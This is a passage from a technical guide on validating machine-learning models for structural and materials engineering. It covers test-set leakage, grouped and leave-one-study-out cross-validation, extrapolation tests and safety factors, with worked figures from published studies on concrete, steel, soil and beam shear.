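3. Train a model with the best setting on all of the remaining records, and predict the outer fold.
4. Repeat for the other four outer folds, choosing the setting afresh each time.

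Each outer round trains 5 × 20 models to choose a setting and one more to make the predictions, so the total is 5 × (5 × 20 + 1), or 505. Ordinary cross-validation of one fixed model trains five. The extra computing is usually practical on data sets of a few hundred beams.

The five outer rounds may choose different settings, which is fine because the result estimates how well the whole procedure works, including the tuning. To get a model for use, the researcher runs the inner comparison once more on all the data. The six-step procedure at the start of this section is equivalent to a single outer round. According to Baygin and colleagues, nesting may add little when researchers fix the model in advance and score it once on a large, untouched test set.

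### A test set that guided training

Parida, Bose and colleagues (2022), in *Machine learning based surrogate modeling with SVD enabled training*, describe a case of leakage with unusual candour. They wanted a fast substitute for earthquake simulations of one-storey and three-storey buildings. They extracted 40 basic wave shapes from 22 pairs of recorded ground motions and combined them with random weights to create 500,000 artificial earthquakes. Each simulation also used random values for the building's stiffness, yield stress and damping. They used 90% of the results for training and 10% for testing.

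The best model was a neural network with ten layers. Parida and colleagues used its error on the test set to decide when to stop training, and they say that the test set also indirectly influenced the settings of the other algorithms. They acknowledge that this leaked some information, and they then checked the network against new simulations. For 50 new artificial earthquakes, the median error in the peak roof displacement of the one-storey building was 9%. For a real recording of the 1989 Loma Prieta earthquake, it was 16%. The corresponding errors for the three-storey building were 8% and 14%.

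Using the test error to decide when to stop training probably did little harm here, because chance has little effect on an error measured over 50,000 records. Whether the later checks were independent is a more serious question. The 50 artificial earthquakes are new combinations of the same 40 wave shapes. The Loma Prieta recording, from a station in Hollister, was not among the original motions, but two other recordings of the same earthquake were. The 16% error is therefore for a new recording of an earthquake already in the data, and a wholly new earthquake could be harder to predict.

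### Which kinds of leakage matter most

Roth used 2,047 data sets from many fields to measure how different mistakes affect cross-validation scores. For each data set, he ran a correct five-fold cross-validation and another with the same folds but a single deliberate mistake. The models classified cases as "yes" or "no", and the score was the AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random "yes" case above a random "no" case. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

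| Mistake | Average rise in AUC |
|---|---|
| Scaling the inputs with all the data | 0.000 |
| Stopping training according to the test error | 0.008 |
| Choosing an algorithm by its test score | 0.013 |
| Copying test records into the training data (10% duplication, flexible models) | 0.013 to 0.026 |
| Reporting the best of 10 model configurations by test score | 0.040 |
| Reporting the best of 10 random seeds | 0.045 |

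A random seed is the starting number for the random choices an algorithm makes, so changing it gives a slightly different forest from the same data and settings.

Scaling the data before the split, the mistake textbooks warn about most, had no measurable effect. Choosing a model by its test score had a much larger one. Duplicate records had the smallest effect on simple models, a larger effect on XGBoost and random forests, and the largest on single decision trees, which can memorise individual records. Selecting inputs before the split made almost no difference on ordinary data sets, but it raised the AUC by 0.018 on average in those with more than one input for every ten records. Some collections of structural experiments are small enough for this to be a concern.

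Choosing by the test score is also riskier with small data sets. Reporting the best of ten configurations raised the AUC by 0.083 with 100 records, 0.049 with 500 and 0.039 with 10,000. Part of this rise is real, because Roth compared the winner with a configuration picked at random, and some configurations are better than others. He estimates that luck accounts for about 90% of the rise at around 2,000 records and about 10% at 10,000. The figure for random seeds also needs care. In a separate comparison with random forests alone, the best of ten seeds gained only 0.016, and for logistic regression, which gives the same result with every seed, the gain was zero.

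The ranking may not carry over to structural engineering. Roth did not study numerical predictions such as strength. More importantly, he measured the effect of splitting related records between training and test data on only one data set, about clicks on advertisements, where the effect was 0.01. Public data sets rarely include the labels needed to study it. Structural databases consist largely of related records, so splitting them this way could easily be their most serious kind of leakage.

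### The cold-formed steel example

Zaker Esteghamati and colleagues made a direct comparison on structural data, predicting shear strength for the 3,512 simulated steel channels mentioned earlier (Degtyarev, 2021). They first tried 18 kinds of model with light automatic tuning and ordinary ten-fold cross-validation. By this measure, the tree-based models were clearly better, with an RMSE of around 5,000 against roughly 21,000 for the linear models.

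Thickness and slot length, which occur in only nine combinations, were by far the most important inputs in a random forest and correlated most closely with strength. With random folds, the training data include channels from all nine combinations.

They repeated the cross-validation with the folds formed by combination, so that each model had to predict channels whose pairing of thickness and slot length it had never seen. They compared four models:

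- a random forest that considers three randomly chosen inputs at each branch
- a "tuned" forest that considers all 14 inputs at each branch
- a full linear model, with every input and no interactions
- a selected linear model, which predicts the logarithm of strength from thickness, slot length and the product of the two

The table gives their results. The paper abbreviates the second measure as MAE, but it is the median absolute error, not the mean.

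| Model | RMSE, random folds | RMSE, grouped folds | Median absolute error, random folds | Median absolute error, grouped folds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 11,927 | 27,240 | 3,763 | 10,055 |
| Tuned random forest | 5,591 | 37,320 | 684 | 14,241 |
| Full linear model | 20,830 | 26,674 | 11,180 | 15,231 |
| Selected linear model | 20,356 | 24,106 | 3,833 | 4,713 |

With grouped folds, the tuned forest goes from best to worst by RMSE. Its RMSE is nearly seven times as high and its median error about 21 times as high, while the selected linear model's RMSE rises by only 18%. Zaker Esteghamati and colleagues add that the forests did badly even on combinations in the middle of the range, where one might expect them to interpolate well.

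Tuning made the forest more accurate under random folds and less accurate under grouped ones. A likely reason is that a forest that can use all 14 inputs at every branch can separate the nine combinations almost perfectly, so it learns a typical strength for each instead of a trend across them. The inner folds used for tuning should therefore follow the same grouping as the outer ones. Otherwise, tuning will favour models that are good at identifying groups already in the training data.

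Zaker Esteghamati and colleagues conclude that the linear models outperformed the forests under grouped folds. Both linear models do have lower RMSE than the forests, but the full linear model's is only 2% lower than the ordinary forest's, a difference that means little with nine groups. The full linear model also has the highest median absolute error of the four models. Its error changes less between the two kinds of folds than the forests' errors do, mainly because it is inaccurate in both.

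Only the selected linear model does better than the forests on both measures, but it had an advantage because the researchers chose its form after looking at correlations and plots of the complete data set, including the combinations it was later tested on. The model has only four fitted constants, so it can't have memorised much, and I expect the leakage to be small.

A stricter comparison would have repeated the choice of form within each training set. The model also makes some very large errors. Its RMSE under grouped folds is about five times its median absolute error, whereas the ratio would be about 1.5 if the errors were normally distributed.

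The researchers also used the complete data set to choose the groups. They picked the two inputs the forest relied on most, then withheld combinations of those inputs. That makes the comparison a good stress test, but 37,320 is not a neutral estimate of the tuned forest's error on new channels. Grouping by a less important input, such as slot spacing, would probably have raised the error much less. The example shows convincingly that the RMSE of 5,591 applies only to thicknesses and slot lengths already in the data. The same paper's second example, on wall drift, concerns the choice of inputs.

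### When random folds are the right choice

Random folds are appropriate when future cases will resemble the recorded ones. If a manufacturer makes channels in only those nine combinations and wants to vary the other dimensions, the relevant RMSE is the tuned forest's 5,591, and the forest is a much better choice than either linear model. For a designer considering a tenth combination, the grouped results are more relevant. Baygin and colleagues therefore advise researchers to decide what will be new when the model is used, and only then choose a split.

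| What will be new in use | What to keep together in a fold |
|---|---|
| A new batch of a recorded mix | All results from one batch |
| A new mix | All ages and repeats of one mix |
| A specimen from a new laboratory | All specimens from one study or laboratory |
| A new combination of thickness and slot length | All simulations of one combination |

Random folds suit the infrastructure project in *Comparative Assessment of Concrete Compressive Strength Prediction at Industry Scale*. Its 142 mixes have nearly 500 strength records each on average, and the next delivery of concrete will usually be one of those mixes, so a randomly chosen batch is a reasonable stand-in for it.

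Even there, a random split has two weaknesses. Technicians normally break cylinders at both 7 and 28 days, so the 7-day strength of a batch can be in the training set when its 28-day strength is in the test set. That is fair only if the engineer will also have the 7-day result when using the model. The records also run from May 2021 to May 2025, and a random split lets the model learn from later deliveries when it predicts earlier ones. If the cement or the suppliers changed over that time, training on the earlier years and testing on the last one would be more realistic. Roth found that random folds raised the AUC by an average of 0.023 on 14 data sets with genuine dates, mostly in fields such as card fraud, where patterns change over time.

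## Testing on studies and ranges the model has not seen

Engineers usually want predictions for specimens from laboratories or sites that aren't in the database. A random test set is a poor guide to how accurate those predictions will be, because nearly every specimen in it comes from a laboratory that also supplied training specimens.

### What specimens from one study share

Suppose a laboratory mixes its concrete with damp aggregate and doesn't allow for the extra water. Its concretes come out about 5 MPa weaker than others with the same recorded proportions. The database has no column for aggregate moisture, so a model cannot learn the real cause. But if this laboratory always used 1,050 kg of coarse aggregate per cubic metre and cured its specimens at 23 °C, a flexible model can identify its concretes from those two numbers and predict 5 MPa less for them. This improves predictions for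 the laboratory's other specimens, including any in a random test set, but not for specimens from a new laboratory with different practices.

According to Pacheco-Torgal and Iqbal (2026) in *Machine Learning for Alkali-Activated Concrete*, one research group's concretes share features that the numerical inputs leave out, such as the mixing sequence, the source of the aggregate and the storage of materials or specimens. For beams, these shared features could include the stiffness of the loading frame and the speed of loading.

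Leave-one-study-out validation removes the advantage of training on data from the study being tested. It is grouped cross-validation with one published study in each fold, so the model predicts each study after training only on the others, and researchers can record the errors for each study.

If one laboratory published several papers, grouping the data by publication can still put that laboratory's specimens in both the training and test sets, which makes the test set somewhat easier to predict. Grouping by laboratory is stricter, where the records allow it.

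### Alkali-activated concrete: 85 held-out studies

Alkali-activated concrete replaces Portland cement with industrial by-products, mostly fly ash and blast-furnace slag, which harden when mixed with an alkaline activator. The largest curated public data set for it has 1,630 mixes from 106 publications. Pacheco-Torgal and Iqbal modelled the 963 mixes with a usable 28-day strength. Their 17 inputs cover the amounts of binder, activator, water and aggregate, the curing, the binder chemistry, and the specimen shape (cube or cylinder). Cylinders crush at a lower stress than cubes of the same concrete, so Pacheco-Torgal and Iqbal divided the cylinder strengths by 0.82, a factor derived mainly from ordinary concrete.

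The study trained four models on 770 randomly chosen mixes and tested them on the other 193. It used only the training set for preprocessing and tuning, and XGBoost was the only model tuned. It then repeated the training and testing, holding out one publication at a time. Only 86 of the publications had usable strengths, and one of those had a single mix, for which R² is undefined, so there were 85 folds.

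| Model | R², random test set | RMSE, random test set (MPa) | Median R², held-out studies | Studies with negative R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | 0.801 | 7.21 | −0.328 | 49 of 85 |
| Random forest | 0.760 | 7.92 | −0.304 | 53 of 85 |
| Gradient boosting | 0.740 | 8.26 | −0.523 | 54 of 85 |
| Linear regression | 0.353 | 13.01 | −0.691 | 71 of 85 |

XGBoost reached an R² of 0.5 or more in only 14 of the 85 studies. The random forest had a slightly better median R² but more folds with a negative R², so there is no clear reason to prefer either model. Linear regression did worst throughout. A simple model predicted new groups best in the cold-formed steel example, but simplicity alone is evidently not enough to make a model predict new groups well.

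If anything, the procedure made the models look better than they were, because it counted papers from the same laboratory as separate studies and tuned XGBoost on data that included mixes from studies later held out.

The XGBoost model also relied heavily on specimen shape. Shape ranked first by XGBoost's own importance measure and second, after slag content, by SHAP values, which divide each prediction among the inputs. This is odd, because Pacheco-Torgal and Iqbal had already converted the cylinder strengths to cube strengths. Their conversion factor of 0.82 may be wrong for this material. But most studies used only one shape, so the shape input may also partly identify the study, including its testing standard and laboratory practices. Retraining the models without that input would help distinguish between the two explanations, and Pacheco-Torgal and Iqbal list this as future work.

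### What the negative scores mean

The fall from 0.801 to −0.328 exaggerates the loss of accuracy, because R² depends on how much the strengths vary as well as on the size of the errors. The first figure covers mixes from many studies, and strengths in the full modelling set have a standard deviation of 16.4 MPa. Each of the 85 later scores covers a single study, whose strengths may vary much less, so some of the fall could occur without any increase in error. For example, if a study's strengths have a standard deviation of 6 MPa, an RMSE of 7.21 MPa, the same as on the random test set, gives an R² of 1 − (7.21/6)², or −0.44.

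A median R² of −0.328 means that in the middle-ranking study, the RMSE was about 1.15 times the standard deviation of that study's own strengths. The paper doesn't give the held-out errors in megapascals. Pacheco-Torgal and Iqbal put the pooled R², RMSE and MAE, and the size of each fold, in the files released with their code. The studies average only about 11 mixes each, so one odd result can change a study's R² drastically, which makes the median a sensible choice.

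The held-out study's own average is also a demanding reference, because nobody knows it until the experiments are finished. Before then, a realistic baseline is the average of the training data, about 44 MPa. For a study with an average of 55 MPa and a standard deviation of 8 MPa, predicting 44 MPa every time gives an R² of −(11/8)², or about −1.9. A model that scored −0.33 on that study would be a big improvement. Pacheco-Torgal and Iqbal did not report this baseline, which they too list as work to be done. Without it, we can't tell whether XGBoost is better than predicting the training average, or by how much.

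A model can have a negative R² and still rank mixes perfectly. Suppose five mixes have strengths of 30, 35, 40, 45 and 50 MPa, and a model predicts 10 MPa too little for each. R² is −1, but the predicted order is correct. A laboratory looking for the strongest mix could use the model without correction, and a couple of experiments would reveal the offset.

Pacheco-Torgal and Iqbal also say that they measured the size of the gap, not its cause. Shared laboratory habits are a plausible explanation, but the studies may also differ in the mixes they cover, their testing standards or the reactivity of their slag. The released code includes a useful check that trains a classifier to identify the source study from the 17 inputs. If the classifier succeeds, a strength model could also identify studies from those inputs, although this wouldn't prove that it does.

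The study is strong evidence that an R² of 0.801 doesn't apply to concrete from a new laboratory, but much weaker evidence of how large the errors there would be.

### Steel: new grades, families and sources

Pooling all the held-out predictions before calculating R² makes the comparison with a random split fairer. *SteelAgent* (Volkov, Sultimov and colleagues, 2026) reports pooled scores for predicting the tensile strength of steel from its composition and heat treatment. Its 1,636 records come from several sources and cover 594 grades, which belong to broader families such as carbon steel or duplex stainless steel. The table gives the results for gradient boosting. The last column comes from a related model that predicts a range for each steel, intended to contain the measured strength 90% of the time.

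| Held out | R² | RMSE (MPa) | Measurements inside the 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random records | 0.859 | 114 | 91.0% |
| Whole grades | 0.669 | 175 | 83.1% |
| Whole families | 0.113 | 218 | 76.1% |
| Whole sources | 0.169 | 277 | 37.6% |

Here the errors themselves grow, from 114 to 277 MPa. RMSE is highest for new sources, but R² is lowest for new families because the family comparison uses a filtered set of 1,351 records whose strengths vary less. The standard deviation of these strengths, calculated from R² and RMSE, is about 232 MPa, compared with 304 MPa for the full set.

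The last column is probably the most worrying for a designer. The ranges should contain 90% of the measurements, but with new sources almost two-thirds fell outside them. The ranges averaged 412 MPa wide, hardly wider than the earlier 378 MPa. The method sets their width from errors on earlier records, so the 90% holds only if new records resemble the earlier ones.

Pooled scores can also make a model look better than it is. CatBoost, another gradient-boosting algorithm, had a pooled R² of 0.354 on new families, but its R² was negative within eight of the twelve families reported. A model can get a positive pooled score by distinguishing strong families from weak ones, even if it can't distinguish between steels in the same family. Both the pooled score and the results for each group are therefore worth reporting.

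### Soil: evidence about the cause

*A Large Open Multi-Energy Corpus of Soil Compaction Tests, with Machine-Learning Baselines* includes the baseline that the concrete study lacks. Its models predict the maximum density to which a soil can be compacted from routine measurements such as the proportion of fine particles. The researchers took 2,854 laboratory results from six sources and divided them into 162 groups, mostly by publication, site or US state. The table compares XGBoost with TabPFN, a neural network trained in advance on artificial data sets. Errors are in tonnes per cubic metre.

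| Folds | R², XGBoost | R², TabPFN | MAE, TabPFN | MAE, training average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.819 | 0.824 | 0.066 | 0.178 |
| Whole groups held out | 0.722 | 0.727 | 0.086 | 0.180 |
| Whole sources held out | 0.392 | 0.520 | 0.116 | 0.196 |

The random and grouped folds have the same number of training records, so a shortage of data can't explain the loss of about 0.10 in R². The many duplicates mentioned earlier explain little of it, because merging them lowered the random-fold R² by only 0.005. The most likely cause is therefore the shared origin of the records.

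The further drop in accuracy when whole sources are held out is harder to interpret, because one source supplies 69% of the records and holding it out leaves only 878 for training. Even so, TabPFN's error is about 40% lower than the error from always predicting the training average, so a model that loses much of its accuracy on new sources can still be worth using.

Holding out sources also showed that one way of handling missing values was much worse than another, a difference that random folds did not reveal. XGBoost can handle missing values itself, or researchers can fill each gap with the median and add an input that marks it. With random folds, the two methods were practically equal, with R² values of 0.819 and 0.817. With sources held out, R² was 0.392 with XGBoost's own handling and 0.597 with median filling.

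A simple equation with five fitted constants also lost less accuracy than a gradient-boosted model with seven inputs when tested on sources left out of the fitting. On the 2,720 records where the equation applies, its R² fell from 0.710 with random folds to 0.579 with sources held out, while the gradient-boosted model's R² fell from 0.821 to 0.590. The equation had some advantage because the researchers chose its form using data from every source, including those held out.

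The study also left out each of the 162 groups in turn and reported the error in physical units. XGBoost's MAE was 0.066 in the median group, 0.110 at the 90th percentile and 0.268 in the worst group. For small groups, these errors are more informative than a median R², and they show how badly the model can predict a soil it has not seen.

### Testing beyond the range of the data

A held-out study may differ from the training data only in the laboratory it came from. To test whether a model can extrapolate, researchers instead deliberately hold out specimens that are larger than those in the training data or of a different kind.

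Using their database of blended cements, Li and colleagues trained XGBoost on concretes made with plain Portland cement or with one substitute, such as slag, and tested it on concretes with two or three substitutes. Even with the full training set, the RMSE was over 14 MPa, substantially worse than on a random test set. They then moved some of the records with two or three substitutes into the training data. Lowering the RMSE to 10 MPa took about 50 of these records if the inputs included the binder's chemistry and fineness, and more than 100 if they did not.

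Those figures may be optimistic. Li and colleagues chose the extra records at random, so some probably came from the same publications as the remaining test records, or even from the same mixes at other ages. Fifty results from one laboratory might improve predictions less for another laboratory's concretes.

Site concrete is also unfamiliar to a model trained on laboratory data. DeRousseau, Laftchiev and colleagues (2019), in *A comparison of machine learning methods for predicting the compressive strength*, trained models on 311 slag-free laboratory concretes from the UCI repository and applied the best one to 1,681 mixes from the Colorado Department of Transportation. Laboratory-trained models tended to overestimate the strength of site concrete, which is an unsafe error, and adding site data to the training set reduced the overestimation. Air content may be part of the reason. Air weakens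 concrete, and the site mixes contained 6.6% air on average, but the laboratory dataset does not record air content.

For a numerical input such as beam depth, the procedure is:

1. Choose a limit, say 508 mm, and train only on beams shallower than that.
2. Predict the deeper beams, and plot the measured-to-predicted ratio against depth.
3. Repeat with other limits to see how quickly the errors grow beyond them.
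4. Apply the design code's equation to the same deep beams for comparison.

In the database of 784 shear experiments described earlier, a depth limit of 508 mm would leave about 680 beams for training and 100 for testing. A random forest can't reproduce the fall in shear stress beyond the limit, so the ratio will probably drop further below one as the beams get deeper. Doing well on this test only shows that a model can extrapolate to the deepest beams in the database. There is nothing to check its predictions against for an outrigger beam 6 m deep, so the engineer has to rely on mechanics.

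Witman and Schindler (2024), in *MatFold*, recommend a series of increasingly strict splits between training and test data. In their tests on the computed energy needed to remove an atom from a crystal, the average error on materials containing a chemical element absent from the training data was about 2.5 times the error on a random split. A similar series for concrete could hold out random records, then whole mixes, then whole studies, and finally a range of strengths or a type of cement.

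Another option is to split the data by date or by the measured value itself. Training on the weaker concretes and predicting the strongest is a good test for a model meant to find mixes stronger than any in the data. An engineer can't use this test to decide when to trust a prediction, because the strength of a new concrete isn't known in advance.

### Stating a range of validity

Published models should come with a statement of where they apply, including at least the lowest and highest value of each input in the training data. The soil compaction study gives these limits for its equations, which cover, for example, soils with 1.5 to 100% fine particles and a specific gravity of 2.30 to 2.94. The released software also flags any input outside the limits.

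Limits on individual inputs do not exclude unusual combinations. A database may contain deep beams and heavily reinforced beams but hardly any that are both, and a deep, heavily reinforced beam would still pass every limit. Data can also be sparse within a single input's range. The soil data cover four levels of compaction effort, from 355 to 2,693 kJ/m³, but 96.5% of the records have the same standard value, and all 101 exceptions come from one source. XGBoost trained without that source had an R² of −0.49 on it.

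Researchers can measure how far a new specimen is from the training data by putting the inputs on a common scale and calculating the distance to its nearest neighbours in the training set. If they do this for each held-out specimen and plot the leave-one-study-out errors against distance, they can see where the errors become unacceptable and use that distance as the limit for applying the model. If the errors don't grow with distance, the distance probably leaves out something important, such as an unrecorded property of the cement.

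The statement should also cover details such as the types of material, the testing standards, the number of source studies and whether the data come from laboratories or building sites. The accuracy quoted beside it should match the intended use, so a model offered to engineers everywhere should be quoted with its error on held-out studies. Pacheco-Torgal and Iqbal restrict their own models to exploring the data set and screening mixes within its range, and advise against using them to design mixes without validation on independent experiments.

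### New experiments after the model is fixed

All the tests above use results that already existed when the researchers built the model. They selected even the held-out sources, converted them to common definitions and screened them by their own rules. A new laboratory might use a different mould or hammer, so the soil compaction study treats its model's loss of accuracy on held-out sources as a lower bound on the loss to expect with a new laboratory's data.

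In a prospective experiment, researchers fix the model and publish its predictions for untested specimens before testing them. The results can't leak into the model because they don't exist until after it is finished, and the researchers can't adjust the model or drop specimens it predicted poorly without others noticing. Pacheco-Torgal and Iqbal consider validation on new, independent experiments the only way to establish that a model is valid outside its data set.

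The choice of specimens matters more than their number. They should represent the intended use and, if possible, come from laboratories that supplied no training data. Cases where the model and the design code disagree strongly are especially useful, because the tests can show which prediction is closer to the measured value. Testing nominally identical specimens helps separate the model's errors from ordinary scatter.

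A few experiments can expose a serious fault in a model, even if they are too few to give a precise R². Suppose a model gives a 90% range for each of ten new specimens. If the ranges do cover 90% of results and misses are independent, the chance that four or more results fall outside their ranges is about 1.3%. If the true coverage is 37.6%, as it was for new sources of steel, the chance is about 96%. Predictions for specimens from the same laboratory tend to miss together, so ten specimens from several laboratories are better evidence than ten from one.

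The drawback of new experiments is their cost. Most laboratories can afford to test ten concrete mixes but not ten beams 2 m deep. Xu and colleagues found scatter of around 22% among similar beams, so agreement between the prediction and a single large-beam test is only weak support for the model.

### Models for a single plant or laboratory

These tests are too harsh for a model used in only one concrete plant if the training data came from that plant and its materials and products stay much the same. The soil compaction study accepts a random split for data from one laboratory, and Volkov and colleagues likewise distinguish predicting another batch of a familiar steel from predicting an unfamiliar one. For the familiar steel, the relevant RMSE is closer to 114 MPa than to 277 MPa.

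The objection doesn't hold for a model trained on published results from elsewhere. For such a model, the plant is a new study, however narrow its range of products, so leave-one-study-out validation is a realistic test.

The producer can improve the model's predictions by adding the plant's own results to the training data. Researchers can estimate how many results are needed by holding out a study, returning five of its specimens to the training set, predicting the rest, and then repeating the test with ten or twenty. If the new laboratory's results differ from the training data mainly by a constant offset, a few specimens may be enough.

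Volkov and colleagues suggest tracking how often new measurements fall inside the predicted ranges to notice when a plant's own model goes out of date. For ranges meant to contain 90% of measurements, a fall below 85% could prompt an investigation, though they haven't established how often that threshold would raise a false alarm.

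## Checking for bias against measured strengths and design codes

R² and RMSE treat overestimates and underestimates of strength alike, so researchers have to check the direction of the errors separately. If a model overestimates a beam's strength by 20%, the engineer may design a beam that fails under a load it should carry, whereas an underestimate of the same size makes the owner pay for unnecessary concrete and steel.

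### The measured-to-predicted ratio

The usual tool is the measured-to-predicted ratio, y/p. A ratio of 0.8 means that the specimen failed at 80% of its predicted strength, so any ratio below one is an unsafe prediction. Four numbers describe the ratios for a test set:

- the mean, which shows the average bias
- the coefficient of variation (CoV), which is the standard deviation divided by the mean and shows the scatter
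- the share of specimens with a ratio below one
- the lowest ratio, which shows the worst unsafe error

Other names for this ratio are "model factor", "model uncertainty" and "test-to-prediction ratio". Some papers use its inverse, so that values above one indicate unsafe predictions.

For each of the five beams that failed at 100 to 500 kN, one model predicts a strength 20 kN too high, and another predicts a strength 20 kN too low.

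| Measured (kN) | High model (kN) | Ratio | Low model (kN) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 120 | 0.83 | 80 | 1.25 |
| 200 | 220 | 0.91 | 180 | 1.11 |
| 300 | 320 | 0.94 | 280 | 1.07 |
| 400 | 420 | 0.95 | 380 | 1.05 |
| 500 | 520 | 0.96 | 480 | 1.04 |
| Mean ratio | | 0.92 | | 1.11 |
| CoV | | 5.0% | | 6.9% |
| Unsafe predictions | | 5 of 5 | | 0 of 5 |

Both models have an R² of 0.98 and an RMSE of 20 kN. But one of them is unsafe because it overestimates the strength of every beam, including the weakest by 20%.

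A wrong mean is easy to correct, because multiplying all of a model's predictions by its mean ratio brings the mean to one and leaves the CoV unchanged. Scatter is harder to remove, and so is a bias that differs between kinds of beam. A model with ratios of 0.8 for deep beams and 1.2 for shallow ones has a mean ratio of one if the test set contains equal numbers of each.

### Plotting the errors

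Researchers can find this kind of bias by plotting the ratio for every test specimen against each input. If the points fall below one as depth increases, the model is unsafe for deep beams, whatever the overall mean ratio. Dividing the specimens into depth ranges and marking the mean ratio of each helps, because a few large beams are easy to overlook among many small ones.

It also helps to plot the residual, y − p. The model that is 20 kN too high everywhere has a constant residual of −20 kN, while its ratio rises from 0.83 to 0.96. The earlier model that was 20% too high everywhere has a constant ratio of 0.83, while its residual goes from −20 to −100 kN. A flat residual plot therefore suggests a constant offset, and a flat ratio plot suggests a proportional error.

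One plot should also have strength on the horizontal axis, because models often underpredict the strongest specimens. A random forest averages the strengths of training specimens, so it can't predict more than the strongest of them, and where strong specimens are scarce it averages in weaker ones. Underprediction wastes material but is safe. The same averaging raises predictions for the weakest specimens, which is unsafe.

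Residuals should be plotted against predicted strength, because plotting them against measured strength creates a trend even for a good model. Some specimens are strong partly by chance, which no model can predict, so their measured strengths tend to exceed the predictions. For a model with no bias at any predicted strength, the correlation between residual and measured strength is √(1 − R²), or 0.45 when R² is 0.80. Predicted strength is also the only one of the two that an engineer knows when using the model.

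### The 784 beams without stirrups

David, Olalusi and colleagues (2024), in *Suitability of Mechanics-Based and Optimized Machine Learning-Based Models in the Shear Strength*, compared seven learned models with three based on mechanics, using 784 experiments on slender beams without stirrups. They trained the learned models on a random 75% of the beams. The best mechanics-based model, by Tran, adds the shear carried by the uncracked concrete to the shear carried across the crack, which it calculates from the energy needed to open a crack. The table compares the models on the 196 beams not used for training.

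| Model | Mean ratio | CoV | Lowest ratio | Lower quartile | Upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | 1.00 | 14% | 0.38 | 0.91 | 1.06 |
| Gradient boosting | 1.00 | 14% | 0.39 | 0.93 | 1.14 |
| Random forest | 1.01 | 19% | 0.44 | 0.92 | 1.08 |
| Neural network | 0.95 | 19% | 0.56 | 0.89 | 1.09 |
| AdaBoost | 0.80 | 24% | 0.22 | 0.60 | 0.97 |
| Tran's model | 1.07 | 17% | 0.68 | 0.95 | 1.16 |

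XGBoost has the highest reported R², 0.974, although the paper's formula is for r². It also has no average bias and slightly less scatter than Tran's model. AdaBoost, an older boosting algorithm, is unsafe, since at least three-quarters of its ratios are below one.

The lowest ratios are more troubling. One beam failed at 38% of the strength XGBoost predicted. A typing mistake in the database is unlikely to explain this, because the same beam reached at least 68% of Tran's prediction. XGBoost's prediction must therefore have been at least about 1.8 times Tran's. An engineer could have noticed that disagreement before the test, which is a good reason to run a mechanics-based calculation alongside a learned model.

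Basing a model on mechanics does not guarantee safe predictions either. Over all 784 beams, the other two mechanics-based models had a CoV of 25% and lowest ratios of 0.28 and 0.31.

David and colleagues also correlated the ratios with each input. For the random forest, the ratio had a correlation of −0.29 with slenderness (the distance from load to support, divided by depth), so its predictions tended to be less safe for more slender beams. XGBoost's correlations were weaker. The text gives their range as −0.082 to 0.13, but the paper's table includes a correlation of −0.17 with depth, which suggests less safe predictions for deeper beams. This correlation is small, but with 196 beams it is a little over twice what chance would typically produce. It is also a crude summary, because three-quarters of the beams are no deeper than 336 mm and largely determine its value.

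The paper first describes XGBoost as underpredicting the capacity of the strongest beams, and later as overestimating it where data are scarce. Both could be true of different beams. A plot of the ratio against predicted strength would show which error is more common.

### Fair comparisons with design codes

Comparing a learned model with a code equation is harder because the code equation is meant to underestimate strength. The first step is to remove the safety factors and use measured material strengths instead of the reduced design values. Some conservatism may remain, as in the old ACI shear equation. This raises the equation's RMSE and its mean ratio of measured to predicted strength, but not the CoV of that ratio, so the CoV is the fairest of the usual statistics.

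In *Application of machine learning to reduce model uncertainty and enable resource-efficient design*, Lux, Sundheim and colleagues (2026) compared XGBoost with Eurocode 2, the European concrete code, for punching shear, in which a column breaks through the slab it supports. They trained XGBoost on 277 slabs and compared it with the code on 82 test slabs, after excluding very thin slabs and very strong concretes so as not to judge the code on impractical cases.

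| Model | R² | RMSE (kN) | Mean ratio | CoV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | 0.972 | 66 | 1.02 | 10.4% |
| Eurocode 2 | 0.939 | 118 | 1.15 | 16.6% |

The R² values are close, but the ratios differ. If the ratios are lognormally distributed with these means and CoVs, about 45% of XGBoost's predictions would be unsafe before any safety factor is applied, compared with 23% of the design code's. XGBoost's lower scatter is an advantage on these slabs, but its raw predictions are less safe as design values.

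The comparison still favours XGBoost in one respect, because the database contains 73 series of experiments and a random split puts slabs from the same series in both the training and test sets. The code equation was not fitted to this training set, although its writers may have used some of the older experiments, including ones in the test set. A fairer comparison would hold out whole series and refit the code equation's leading constant to the slabs used to train XGBoost.

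Some comparisons are less fair than this. Degtyarev and Hicks (2022), in *Reliability-based design shear resistance of headed studs in solid slabs*, predicted the strength of the steel studs that tie a concrete slab to a steel beam. Over 332 experiments, the ratios had a CoV of 5.3% for LightGBM, a form of gradient boosting, and 18.6% for the American steel code. But LightGBM was trained on about 80% of those experiments. The paper's plots have the same problem. They show LightGBM's ratios staying level across every input while the code's ratios drift. The drift is useful evidence about the code, but the level ratios are weak evidence of how LightGBM would perform on new studs.

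### How scatter enters a safety factor

Engineers design for a strength that the real member is very unlikely to fall below. The Eurocodes express this with a reliability index, with a typical target of 3.8 over 50 years. Engineers multiply this target by a sensitivity factor of 0.8 for strength, so that they can treat strength separately from loads. The result, 3.04, corresponds to a probability of about 0.0012 that the actual strength is below the design strength.

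If the ratios follow a lognormal distribution with mean m and coefficient of variation V, the prediction must be multiplied by roughly

φ = m × exp(−3.04 V)

For the punching experiments, φ is 0.74 for XGBoost and 0.69 for Eurocode 2. Since the code's predictions are also lower before φ is applied, its design strength is about 60% of the average actual strength, compared with 73% for XGBoost. XGBoost therefore allows about 21% more load at the same nominal reliability. The mean ratio cancels out of this comparison, so the whole gain comes from the lower scatter. The gain would disappear if XGBoost's CoV rose to 16.6% on slabs from new laboratories.

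The same reasoning applies to ordinary equations. *Reliability-based calibration of design code formulas* (2022) reports that the shear formula in *Model Code 2010*, an international guide for concrete design, allows design strengths about 13% larger than Eurocode 2 does at equal target reliability. The paper links the difference to the uncertainty of the models.

A full calculation also includes variation in materials and dimensions. Degtyarev and Hicks use this American formula:

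φ = m × exp(−0.55 β √(V² + 0.05² + 0.09²))

where β is the target reliability index, and 0.05 and 0.09 are the coefficients of variation for fabrication and materials. For studs in normal-weight concrete, the CatBoost model has an m of 0.999 and a V of 0.065, so φ is 0.82 for a β of 3. Those figures include the training specimens. If V were 0.15 on new studs, φ would fall to 0.74.

Their European calculation has more steps:

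1. Compare the predictions with the measured strengths to find a correction factor and the remaining scatter.
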